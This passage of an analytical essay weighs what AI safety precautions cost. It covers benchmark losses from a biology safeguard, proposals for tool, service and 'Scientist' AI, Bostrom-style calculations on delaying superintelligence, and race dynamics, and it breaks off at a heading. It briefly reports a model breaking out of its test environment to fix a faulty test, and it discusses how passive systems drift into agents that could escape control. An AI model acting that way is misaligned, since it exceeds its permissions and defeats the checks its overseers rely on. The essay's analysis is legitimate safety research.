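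Outside testers found that the average hid large differences between fields. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that about 8% of tasks in one broad set of tests went to the weaker model. In a test of long agent tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. The evaluation company Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, first accepting the weaker model's answers and then counting every refusal as a failure. Its overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA, a set of science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and its rank there dropped from second to 94th.

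Counting every refusal as a total loss overstates the loss to someone who can use the weaker model's answer, but is nearly accurate for a biologist who needs what only the stronger model can do. Anthropic says Mythos 5 sped up parts of its own experts' drug design work about tenfold. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology queries, so the loss was greatest in a field where people hope for many of AI's main benefits. A developer could report a tax of less than 5% and still withhold much of what advanced AI could do for medicine.

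Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose a broad filter, and accepted the extra refusals, so that it could release the model while it worked on a narrower one. Waiting would have delayed general access by weeks or months. By August, new training examples and more detailed rules had cut the number of biology requests that went to a weaker model by about 85%. The filter blocked far fewer ordinary medical questions but still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional drug development. It planned to give researchers in that field access after checking who they were.

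Customers also lost some privacy. Anthropic required all customers of these models to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks. The ARC Prize Foundation, which needs to keep its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests on those terms.

### From misuse to takeover

Almost all these measurements show how much usefulness is lost by preventing people from misusing AI, or by preventing AI from giving harmful answers. One of Huang and colleagues' examples of a "harmful" question is a request for "the f word" in Spanish. A model that refuses to answer it could still resist shutdown or escape from its developer's computers. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, so Anthropic expects both to show the same level of misaligned behaviour. The safeguards that separate them mostly restrict what users can get the model to do. A classifier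 that looks for requests about biological weapons would not detect an agent quietly giving itself access to another server while doing someone's bookkeeping.

Preventing takeover might reduce usefulness less than filtering biology questions does. A biology filter blocks useful work because doctors and terrorists can ask similar questions, but hardly any customer wants an AI to seize power. In principle, a precaution that stopped only rogue behaviour would block almost nothing that people legitimately want. Such a precise precaution is hard to find, though. If developers can't tell whether an agent is misaligned, they may have to limit its tools, its independence or the length of its tasks, which reduces the useful work it can do even if it is trustworthy. Researchers also test ways of getting useful work from a model that might be hostile, which comes closer to measuring how much usefulness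 is lost by guarding against takeover.

The other gap in the evidence concerns more capable systems. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their work did not face the problems specific to aligning superhuman systems. Today's filters add little overhead partly because a small classifier can recognise a dangerous answer from a much larger model. If a superintelligent agent could write a plan whose danger neither people nor weaker AIs could see, developers would need much better checking or would have to accept less ambitious work from the agent.

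## How much of the benefit weaker or less autonomous AI could deliver

If developers can't check everything a highly capable agent does, they could build a weaker or less independent system instead. Several researchers argue that people would lose surprisingly little by this. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Takeover risk comes mainly from AI that combines high capability, generality and autonomy.
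2. Most of the benefits need only one or two of these properties.
3. Developers can build AI that lacks at least one of them, and can keep it that way.
4. People can therefore do without the dangerous combination at small cost.

The argument could fail in two ways. If most benefits need all three properties, the limits make people safer but require them to give up much of what advanced AI could offer. If limited systems don't stay limited, people give up benefits and still face the risk.

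### Tool AI

Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* traces the term "tool AI" to a 2011 discussion by Holden Karnofsky, whose example was Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An agent would do the same calculation and then drive the car. Karnofsky thought that programmers could nearly always separate making a plan from carrying it out, and that very capable AI could just show people the plan.

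The fullest recent proposal for relying on more limited AI is Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), which develops an idea he first put forward in 2023. Aguirre is a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. He wants governments to stop anyone building AI that combines autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks), all at or above the level of top human experts. Companies could still build systems that lack one of the three, though he thinks those with the other two would take a lot of work to manage.

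The table applies his three permitted combinations to finding a drug and to running a company's software. The illustrative uses in the last two columns are not his.

| Property held back | Aguirre's example | Finding a drug | Running software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A highly capable general system that only answers | Suggests targets and designs trials for scientists to run | Diagnoses a fault and drafts a repair for an engineer |
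| Generality | A self-driving car | Predicts whether a molecule is toxic | Adds servers when traffic rises |
| Intelligence | A limited personal assistant | Orders supplies and books equipment | Works through a checklist and reports problems |

Two caps on computing would back this up. The total computing behind any model's output could not exceed 10²⁷ operations, and no system could run faster than 10²⁰ operations per second. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the first cap leaves room for about 50 times as much. The speed cap would restrict some systems more than others. By Aguirre's estimates, the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second to keep up with human thought, and the cap would allow over 30,000 times that. But OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, needed something like the full 10²⁰ operations per second to match a person's speed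 on a set of puzzles.

Aguirre would also discourage developers from building the full combination by making them strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm even if no one proves them at fault. In some cases, executives would face personal criminal liability. A developer who could show that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable would face only ordinary liability for its own faults.

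*Engineering the future*, a chapter of Keep The Future Human, argues that people could still have "(almost) everything humanity wants" with weaker or less autonomous AI. Some of the most impressive AI is already narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a hundred-thousandth as much computation as GPT-4. A large job could also be done by a group of components, such as a general model that directs the work, narrow tools that outperform any human, and ordinary code, all exchanging messages that people can read. The group as a whole would be both very general and superhumanly capable, even though no single component would be, so its safety would depend on people staying involved.

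Aguirre's standard of "almost everything" is easier to meet because he excludes some benefits that others hope for. He lists nine ambitions behind the race for superhuman AI and treats only three as clearly good: curing diseases, reversing ageing and developing new energy sources such as fusion. He considers four others, including nanotechnology and mind uploading, as dangerous as they are promising. He dismisses the last two, superhuman advice and superhuman planning, because in practice they mean powerful AI telling people what to do. People who hope AI will help governments make wiser decisions would say he has left out one of the main benefits. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer without the strongest systems, and considers this a real drawback.

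### Many bounded services

Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that people could have AI with superintelligent ability in every field without building a superintelligent agent. He called this arrangement "comprehensive AI services".

Drexler's reasoning starts from how companies make AI. Research and development is a set of tasks, and AI can take over more and more of them. Eventually people could ask for a new service, such as translating a rare language or designing a turbine, and automated development would produce it. The system as a whole could then handle any task by developing whatever service it lacked. In slides for a January 2019 workshop, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, Drexler wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" plays the same role as the "G" in "AGI", artificial general intelligence. In his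 EA Global talk *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he said that agents would still exist, but as products of the system rather than its centre.

Drexler's proposal removes the single agent with broad, open-ended aims but doesn't limit how capable AI systems can be. A translation system might need to know a great deal about the world to translate well, but its job ends when the text is translated. A design job can be split into proposing options, testing them and comparing their costs, with people making the final choice. Drexler also distinguishes taking part in the work from guiding and monitoring it. People could guide and monitor research from outside its main loop without slowing it down. This would preserve more of the speed than requiring people to approve every step, but they would see less of what happens.

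According to one of the report's headings, general-purpose agents "offer no compelling value". That seems too strong, since many people would pay for a machine they could simply tell to make money. The report also warns that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and that further study is needed on how to stop agent-like behaviour from emerging among the services.

Four years later, in the retrospective *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler wrote that his abstract model of AI as many separate services fitted reality quite well, even though language models had turned out very differently from what he had expected. He is partly right, because companies do sell AI this way. But the same general AI model often runs the services for translation, programming and medical advice, so limiting each service does not limit the underlying model.

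### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and co-authors, proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own in the world. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop it.

The system has two parts. One generates theories that might explain the available data and estimates how likely each is to be true. The other answers questions by averaging over those theories:

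P(answer) = sum over all theories of P(answer if the theory is true) × P(theory, given the data)

Suppose a chemist asks whether a compound will damage the liver. One theory, with a probability of 70%, gives a 10% chance of damage, and another, with a probability of 30%, gives a 60% chance. A system that weighs both theories would answer 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 25%. A system that used only the likelier theory would answer 10%. Weighing both makes the system more cautious when the data don't settle which theory is right.

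A Scientist AI could analyse results, suggest which experiment would best distinguish two theories, and help researchers study how to build safe agents, but it couldn't run the experiment itself. Bengio and his co-authors would also use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance that an agent's next action would cause harm and blocks the action if that chance is too high. This plan still relies on agents for some useful work, so its safety depends on whether the estimates are good enough. The paper describes a research programme, so it doesn't show how much performance a finished system would lose.

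### Whether the danger lies in the combination

The first premise fits Carlsmith's account, in which an agent needs planning, persistence and a good understanding of the world, among other things, to seek power dangerously. A protein-folding program has almost none of these. But Aguirre makes exceptions. He would forbid some systems whatever their other properties, such as programs designed to replicate themselves or escape confinement. He would also put a narrow, passive system with expertise in virology under stricter rules because of what people could do with it.

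Passive systems can also gain influence without acting. As Gwern points out, people get driving directions in order to follow them, and the more they trust a tool, the less they check it. If an adviser is much more capable than its users, they can't easily judge its reasons, so the adviser in effect makes the decisions they formally approve.

Drexler's partial remedy is to judge advice by what would happen if someone followed it. Suppose treatment A cures 80% of the patients who take it but only half agree to take it, while treatment B cures 60% and 90% agree. By Drexler's standard, A is the better recommendation. If the adviser were instead scored on the share of all patients cured, B would win by 54% to 40%. Only this second method rewards manipulation, because the adviser could score higher still by learning to frighten patients into accepting A. Drexler concedes that competition may still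 favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

The premise is roughly right about AI seizing power by its own actions, but it is less reliable if people base all their decisions on the advice of a system nobody can check.

### Why agents tend to outperform tools

Gwern argues that AI agents will be both more valuable and more intelligent than AI tools, which counts against the premise that weaker or less autonomous AI could deliver most of the benefits.

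Autonomous AI is more valuable than AI that only advises because people usually want the job done. A driver wants directions only as a means of arriving. Keeping a person in the process also slows it down. If human review takes up half the time of each decision by a trading program, improving the program can at most double the overall speed. As the AI improves, the person may start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where a human and a program play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves. Later, human players mainly chose among the program's suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong part of the screen.

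The claim about intelligence begins with a short proof that the best agent must perform at least as well as the best tool. An agent can always choose to act as a tool and only answer questions, but it has other options too. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is no use, and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. Even then, the proof doesn't show how large the gap is. It also compares only performance, whereas the reason for choosing a tool is safety.

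Gwern's evidence that the gap is large comes from systems that choose what to learn from. When researchers compare several treatments, they can improve their estimates by 50% or more, relative to splitting the patients evenly, if they keep assigning more patients to whichever treatment is proving hardest to assess. But Gwern defines agency so broadly that it includes a neural network choosing which part of an image to examine, which Aguirre's limits would allow. In the medical trial, the program could recommend each week's assignments for a doctor to approve, and almost nothing would be lost. Systems that never act on the outside world by themselves could therefore get much of the advantage in intelligence. Gwern's argument about the economic advantage is harder to answer, because that advantage comes from removing the person.

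Carlsmith also sees much useful work for limited systems, but he guesses, without arguing the point at length, that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, and he warns supporters of restraint not to play them down. He could easily be right about safety research, which can involve thousands of experiments, each depending on the one before. If a person has to approve every step, the research can go no faster than the approvals.

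### What holds the benefits back

Gwern's example of the trading program is an application of Amdahl's law, and the same law gives the best argument for the other side. If a share f of a process becomes s times faster and the rest doesn't change, the whole process becomes

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

times faster. However large s is, the result can't exceed 1/(1 − f). Cleverer AI therefore helps little if most of the time goes on things it can't speed up.

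Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, lists such obstacles in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024): slow experiments and construction, data that doesn't exist yet, systems too complex to predict, and laws and habits that change slowly.

In an example with invented figures, a drug takes 12 years to reach patients, with three years spent on intellectual work, such as choosing a target and designing molecules, and nine on laboratory work, trials and approval. A tool that makes the intellectual work five times faster cuts the total to 9.6 years, and an agent that makes it 50 times faster cuts it to about 9.1. The agent does the intellectual work ten times as fast as the tool, but patients get the drug only about six months sooner.

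This calculation leaves out the quality of the thinking. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If choosing better candidates raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, companies would need to test an average of five candidates for each approved drug instead of ten. Amodei adds that trials are slow largely because they evaluate drugs that barely work, so a drug with a strong effect could be tested faster. Both are reasons to want more capable AI, but not necessarily more autonomous AI, since a passive system can choose a better molecule and doctors can run the trial. Aguirre's cap on computing could therefore deprive patients of more benefit here than his limits on autonomy.

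Autonomy matters more in the laboratory, where an agent connected to robots could design an experiment in the evening, run it overnight and have the next one ready by morning. Amodei imagines a virtual biologist of this kind that does everything a human biologist does, and thinks such systems might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. His list of obstacles supports Aguirre's case, but his forecast assumes the kind of agent that Aguirre doesn't want anyone to build.

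Running a company's software involves far fewer physical obstacles. Suppose a payment system fails at three in the morning. An agent finds the fault in one minute and repairs it in another. A passive system finds the fault just as quickly, but then an engineer has to wake up, read the proposed repair and approve it. That takes 20 minutes, so the outage lasts 22 minutes instead of 2.

The company can avoid most of this loss without a general agent. A narrow program can handle familiar faults by restarting a server or undoing the latest update, and wake the engineer only for the rest. If nine faults in ten are familiar and take two minutes each, and the rest take 22, the average outage is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 22, or 4 minutes. For unfamiliar faults, Drexler's approach would use separate services to read the records, draft a repair and test it on a copy of the system, leaving the engineer less to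 check.

Long projects are harder to do with less autonomous AI. Moving all of a company's data to a new system might involve 300 decisions, each of which depends on the last. If a human takes 10 minutes to approve each one, the AI spends 50 hours waiting. A guardrail like Bengio's could approve each step in seconds and restore most of the speed, but then a capable, general agent would be working without human supervision, with only the guardrail's estimates to prevent a serious mistake. The agent would also need administrator access to most of the company's computers, which a rogue AI would seek too.

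Commercial data gives only a rough idea of how much of AI's present value depends on autonomy. Anthropic's Economic Index of September 2025 classified 77% of business use through the company's programming interface as automation, in which customers hand over a whole task, compared with about half of the conversations in its chat product. Many of these automated tasks, such as sorting an email, are bounded services of the kind Drexler described, so the 77% figure does not necessarily show strong demand for agents. Claude Code, which edits files and runs programs, is more clearly an agent. In its February 2026 funding announcement, Anthropic put Claude Code's annualised revenue at over $2.5 billion, about 18% of the company's $14 billion total. That share leaves out agents that customers build on Anthropic's models. It also includes work that programmers supervise closely, much of which could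 continue under a rule requiring human approval.

The second premise therefore holds up better in medicine than in office work. A passive system might keep most of the benefit where patients, experiments or regulators set the pace, but when a person's approval is the slowest step, the main advantage of an agent is that it removes the person. Curing diseases is closer than shortening outages to what most people mean by AI's main benefits, so Aguirre's case is stronger than the commercial demand for agents would suggest.

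### Keeping limited systems limited

Aguirre has doubts about the third premise. He concedes in a note that greatly increasing any one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous.

Karnofsky separates planning from acting, but if a developer can leave out the part that acts, someone else can put it back. They only need a short program that carries out each step the model suggests, reports the result and asks for the next step. Developers turned language models into agents in much this way. A Scientist AI would face the same problem if people could ask it which action would best achieve a goal and then have a computer carry out its answers. Aguirre suggests training models to be poor at long-range planning or to avoid questions about what to do. Either might work, but an adviser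 that won't recommend an action is not much use to an engineer who urgently needs to know what to do.

A system may also become more agent-like without anyone intending it. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page accompanying Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent. It cites OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a faulty test. Language models also learn from text written by people pursuing goals, so even a model trained only to predict that text can learn to imitate an agent.

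*Tools want to become agents* describes another route, in which someone asks a tool for the best plan that uses the available resources, including the AI itself. The best plan may well be to let the AI act. Drexler's way of scoring advice wouldn't prevent this, because the plan might produce the best results if followed. The user can still refuse, but would be rejecting what looks like the best option.

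The caps on computing are harder to undo than an AI's isolation from the outside world, but they become less effective as methods improve. Aguirre cites research showing that the computing needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable AI followed the same trend for five years, 10²⁷ operations would achieve what took about 10²⁹ at the start. He accepts that governments would then have to lower the cap or regulate capabilities directly.

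For systems with some autonomy, he wants developers to state the probability of a failure and give a good reason to believe the figure. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for example that people can always switch the system off. When he wrote, engineers could prove such things only for short programs and simple properties. Until they can prove them for much larger programs, a passive system stays passive mainly because its operators choose not to connect it. The company with the payment system would have a reason to reconsider that choice after every outage, particularly if a rival's agents were already making repairs without approval.

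## How long a delay in the benefits is worth accepting

Instead of running a capable agent under limits, people could put off building it until they know how to make it safe. Even if every company and government agreed to wait and kept the agreement, around 170,000 people would still die every day, many of them from diseases that superintelligent AI might cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen in the meantime. A delay is worth accepting only if it lowers the risk of takeover by enough to outweigh these deaths and risks.

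### Whose lives Bostrom counts

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. The patient can wait for a better surgeon, but may die waiting. Bostrom works out how long to delay superintelligence if only the interests of people alive today count. He leaves future generations for later work, along with what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation.

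He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence, which he turns into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. If a launch succeeds, everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country and stays there. That risk is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately.

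Suppose the only choice is between launching now and never launching, and x is the chance that a launch kills everyone. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

These limits are surprisingly high, but they come from comparing launching today with never launching. People could also launch later, when the risk is lower, and most of Bostrom's paper is about that choice.

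### A rule for waiting one more year

Let p be the risk of takeover if people launch now, and d the amount by which a year of safety work would lower it. Let h be the background hazard, the chance of dying of something else during that year. Count reaching safe superintelligence as 1 and everything else as 0. Launching now is then worth 1 − p. Someone who waits has to survive the year, with probability 1 − h, and then faces a launch that succeeds with probability 1 − p + d. Waiting is better if

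(1 − h)(1 − p + d) > 1 − p

which rearranges to

d > h(1 − p)/(1 − h)

With a hazard of 0.75% and a takeover risk of 20%, a year's delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by more than 0.0075 × 0.8 / 0.9925, or about 0.6 percentage points. A drop from 20% to 19% would justify the wait, but a drop to 19.5% would not. If the takeover risk is 99%, the threshold falls to 0.008 points, because people lose very little by postponing a launch that will almost certainly fail.

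So how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is. Under this rule, if the risk will never fall, people have no reason to wait and should go ahead today, even if the risk is 99%.

That conclusion is hard to believe, and it comes from leaving out the value of life before superintelligence. By Bostrom's figures, a year of ordinary life is worth about 0.07% (1/1,400) of what a successful launch would give. Adding this to the value of waiting lowers the threshold at 20% risk from 0.60 to 0.53 percentage points. At 99% risk the threshold becomes negative, so people should keep waiting even if safety research is making no progress.

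The rule also looks only one year ahead, so it can wrongly reject a delay if research would achieve little this year but a lot next year. It treats takeover as a total loss for everyone alive, although Bostrom points out that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill all humans. It also assumes that waiting changes nothing else about the launch. However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which weighs a month's added protection against the added exposure in a similar way, notes that a lab that waits will have more computing power when it resumes.

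### How long Bostrom's delays are

Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is 10%, a 20% risk falls to 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. The table gives the delay that maximises expected years of life in the simplest version of his model.

| Share of risk removed each year | 5% risk now | 20% risk now | 80% risk now | 99% risk now |
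|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | Never launch |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years | 35.5 years |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 13.8 years | 15.9 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

The one-year rule explains most of this pattern. With Bostrom's hazard of 2.5%, a year's delay at 20% risk is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by about two percentage points. If progress cuts the risk by 10% a year, the risk falls by exactly two points in the first year and by less each year after that, so the best delay is short. The best delay is also short when progress is very fast, because the work is soon done. Long delays are best only if the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

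The best delay can be short enough that launching advanced AI still carries a risk most people would find appalling. In one version of the model, life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, people discount the future by 3% a year, and they are moderately averse to risk. If the chance that a launch would kill everyone starts at 50% and falls each year by a tenth of its current value, the best delay is 8.4 years, by which time the chance is still 20.6%.

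Bostrom says that changes of this kind shift the results without overturning them. That is fair for most of the table, but some results change a lot. For a risk of 50% that falls by 1% a year, the best delay in the simplest model is zero. Discounting the future by 3% a year raises it to 29 years, doubling the quality of later life brings it back to zero, and risk aversion raises it to 4.4 years.

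Bostrom also drops the assumption that safety work progresses steadily. Researchers can learn more about a dangerous system once it exists, so he supposes that from then on safety work removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months, 25% for the next year, 5 or 10% for five years, and 2% after that. The best pause often ends when one of these periods does. If the system existed today and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would last 1.3 years, until the end of the second period. Bostrom concludes that developers should move quickly until they have a system they could launch, then pause before launching it.

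This advice depends on the burst of progress, which is a guess. Hurrying has no advantage if studying the finished system is no more productive than studying its predecessors, and it is harmful if the system is too dangerous to study.

It also matters whether people would act on what they learn. In another version, nobody knows the risk at the start, and a series of crude tests gives some evidence about it. The best plan is to launch soon after good results and wait longer after bad ones. Testing lengthens or shortens the average delay by up to about two years, depending on the scenario.

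### The death rate behind the short delays

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's hazard of 2.5% a year is too high by an amount that matters, though he says he hasn't fully worked out why their figures differ. His own figure for individual deaths is 0.75% a year, based on about 60 million deaths a year among 8 billion people. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day is almost the same, at about 62 million a year.

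The two figures probably differ because deaths are concentrated in old age. A constant annual death rate of 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it assumes the same risk at every age, and most people alive today have decades before their risk climbs. The share of people who would die during a delay of only a few years is therefore much closer to Carlsmith's figure.

The best length of delay depends heavily on the assumed death rate. In the simplest version of Bostrom's model, with a takeover risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is eight months. Replacing his death rate with 0.75% a year makes it about 11 years. That figure is somewhat too high, because today's population would age during the delay and its death rate would rise. But much of the case for very short delays seems to rest on assuming a death rate about three times today's.

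People could also try to lower their own hazard by having their bodies frozen after death, in the hope that superintelligence could revive them. Even a 50% chance of revival would only halve the hazard, and Carlsmith thinks the chance is well below that.

### People who are not yet born

The strongest objection to Bostrom's framework is that it leaves out everyone who might live later. His own earlier paper, "Astronomical Waste" (2003), argued that if future generations count, even a very long delay in developing technology can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. If humanity could last a billion years, for example, a 10-million-year delay would use up only 1% of that time, so on this view it would be worth accepting if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about one percentage point.

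Delay still carries risk, because humanity could destroy itself in some other way during the wait. McAleese (2022) argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* that postponing superintelligence tends to lower total risk if AI accounts for a large part of it and raise it if AI accounts for a small part. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI, which is roughly 10% over a century. At that rate, and with a takeover risk of 20%, the one-year rule favors waiting if a year's delay would lower the takeover risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. If the takeover risk started at 20% and fell by a tenth of its value each year indefinitely, the best delay would be about 29 years.

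Nobody knows whether safety research could keep up that pace for so long, and Carlsmith expects the early gains to be the easiest. He thinks a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers takeover risk by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future people get. He considers this quite easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. He concludes that if people could start and stop a delay sensibly, a delay of at least a few years would probably be worth it, and potentially quite a bit longer. His judgement about the speed of safety progress is an intuition, as is everyone else's, because no one has measured how much takeover risk a year of research removes.

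The same reasoning counts against demanding near certainty of safety before anyone proceeds. If the takeover risk is already down to 1%, another year of delay benefits people alive today only if it removes about three-quarters of that risk, and benefits humanity in the long run only if it removes a tenth. Carlsmith warns supporters of restraint against insisting on a formal proof of safety without considering what people would lose by waiting for it.

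Even with a civilisation's survival at stake, the acceptable risk may not be tiny. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent. Binder adds that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic asked what Bostrom's reasoning would have implied for earlier generations, who were all going to die too. If the choice were between launching now and never launching, a 3% chance of very long life would have justified a 97% risk of human extinction, and we would probably not be here. Bostrom replied that he doesn't endorse the framework as a complete moral view and regards it as one part of a more plausible mixture. That is reasonable in philosophy, but the short delays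 the framework implies shouldn't then be treated as advice to governments, which are responsible for more than the life expectancy of people now alive.

### Who runs the risk and who gains

Even among people alive today, the best delay differs from person to person. If the takeover risk is 20%, a patient with a 10% chance of dying this year should want to launch now unless a year's wait would cut that risk by about nine percentage points. A healthy 20-year-old has almost no reason to hurry. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor generally have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off should shorten the best delay.

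This argument assumes that the worst off would get the treatment. Suppose that after a successful launch only one person in ten gets the therapies that extend life to 1,400 years, and everyone else still has 40 years left. The average is then 176 years. Launching now still beats never launching, on average, at any risk below 77%. But nine people in ten would face that risk and gain nothing. Access in Carlsmith's sense doesn't guarantee that the therapies would reach everyone, since it requires only that some humans could direct the AI to help. Anyone who wants an early launch for the sake of the poor also needs a plan for getting the benefits to them.

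A further difficulty with Bostrom's surgery comparison is consent, since a patient can refuse surgery but nobody can opt out of a takeover. Critics in the same discussion complained that the comparison gives the patient's decision to a social planner, who also ignores much of what people care about, such as their children's lives and the survival of humanity. Bostrom answered that one can work out the consequences of a choice without deciding who should make it, and that the people who do decide will probably not use an ideal process. He also noted that while concern for children favors waiting, concern for elderly parents favors launching sooner. These replies defend the calculation but not the surgery comparison, which makes a gamble with other people's lives sound like a private medical decision. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent"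 in present circumstances, even though at 58 he has, by Bostrom's reckoning, more to gain from an early launch than most people.

### If the world changes during the delay

The calculations so far assume that the background hazard stays constant during the wait. Weaker AI could raise it, for example by making it easier to design biological weapons. If the yearly hazard doubled from 0.75% to 1.5%, a delay at 20% takeover risk would have to reduce that risk by 1.2 percentage points a year, instead of 0.6, to be worthwhile. In Bostrom's scenario of a dangerous system that exists today and carries a 20% risk, doubling the death rate he assumes shortens the best pause from 1.3 years to under seven months. He expects that any sudden change in the death rate around this time would more likely be an increase, because new dangers can spread faster than new medicines can get through trials.

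Carlsmith shares this worry about rising background risk. It is his biggest doubt about a long delay, but he guesses that the first gains from safety research would still outweigh it. Superintelligence might also bring dangers of its own, even if it never seized power. If it removed only half of the background risk, waiting for it would do only about half as much harm.

Weaker AI could also make waiting less harmful if it delivers some of the medical benefits first. If it cut the death rate by a third, to 0.5% a year, the threshold at 20% risk would fall from 0.6 to 0.4 percentage points, and superintelligence would have less to add. Even the prospect of such progress could justify a longer wait. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that deaths from ageing will drop by 90% within five years. They might then wait 50 years for superintelligence with about the same risk of death as waiting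 ten years now.

### Growth against extinction

In *The AI Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2024) asks when people should continue rapid AI progress and when they should stop, given that AI could speed up growth but might also end humanity. In his first model, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to the summary of a talk he gave to Markus Academy (2023), the planner in one example runs the AI for 40 years. Over that period, consumption grows 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three.

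Those figures imply growth of about 10% a year and an extinction risk of about 1% a year. The example uses logarithmic utility, so the same percentage rise in consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing however rich people already are. Each further year of AI adds about 0.1 units of wellbeing and brings a 1% chance of extinction. People have more to lose as they get richer, and the planner stops when being alive is worth 10 units, because the expected loss from another year (1% of 10) then equals the 0.1 units gained. The 40 years add 4 units, so life must have been worth 6 at the start.

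A one-in-three chance of extinction is a lot to accept for higher incomes, and the result that it is worth accepting depends heavily on the utility function. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that if extra consumption loses value faster than under logarithmic utility, a planner should tolerate very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Most people in rich countries would probably not risk their lives to become much richer.

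People would accept more existential risk from AI if it lengthened their lives than if it only made them richer, because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra goods. In *What point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise* (Stanford SIEPR), Jones explains that halving the death rate raises the existential risk people would accept from 4% to 25% or more. The economic case for running a large risk therefore rests mostly on AI's medical benefits. That case is weaker if narrower or less autonomous AI can provide much of the same benefit, or if clinical trials would delay the cures anyway.

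In Jones's model, a planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI. The danger never falls, so there is no benefit in waiting for safer methods. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* (Houlden, 2024) adds the option of pausing while safety improves. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had settled on choices that were better than nearby alternatives but not the best overall. In the corrected results, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

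## Why competitors cut precautions that cost them speed

The calculations of how long to wait treat humanity as one decision-maker. In practice, companies and countries decide separately, and if one waits alone, a rival may build the same system sooner and with less care. A developer can therefore believe that everyone should slow down and still refuse to be the first to do so.

Competitive pressure is a developer's incentive to take fewer precautions than it would if it had no rivals. Suppose two companies each plan three months of safety tests for a new model. If one tests for only two months, it releases first and wins customers, so the other cuts its tests to two months as well. Neither ends up ahead, and both release their models with a month less testing. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls this a collective action problem, because every company invests less in safety than it would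 prefer and ends up in much the same competitive position.

Four conditions make this likely:

- Precautions cost speed. Nobody gets ahead by dropping a precaution that costs nothing.
- The rivals are close, so a little more speed can change who wins.
- Losing is costly, for example because the winner takes most of the market or can dictate terms to other countries.
- Part of the harm from an accident falls on others, so the developer who takes the risk doesn't pay for all of it.

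A developer may cut precautions even if only its own money is at risk, provided the prize is large enough. But when an accident would hurt everyone, the developer will accept more risk than everyone together would want. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models the contest for the prize and the hazard to others as separate reasons for racing.

A race can reduce safety even if nobody drops any precautions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before a more capable one arrives. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rival countries to cooperate on safety research.

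### A model of the race

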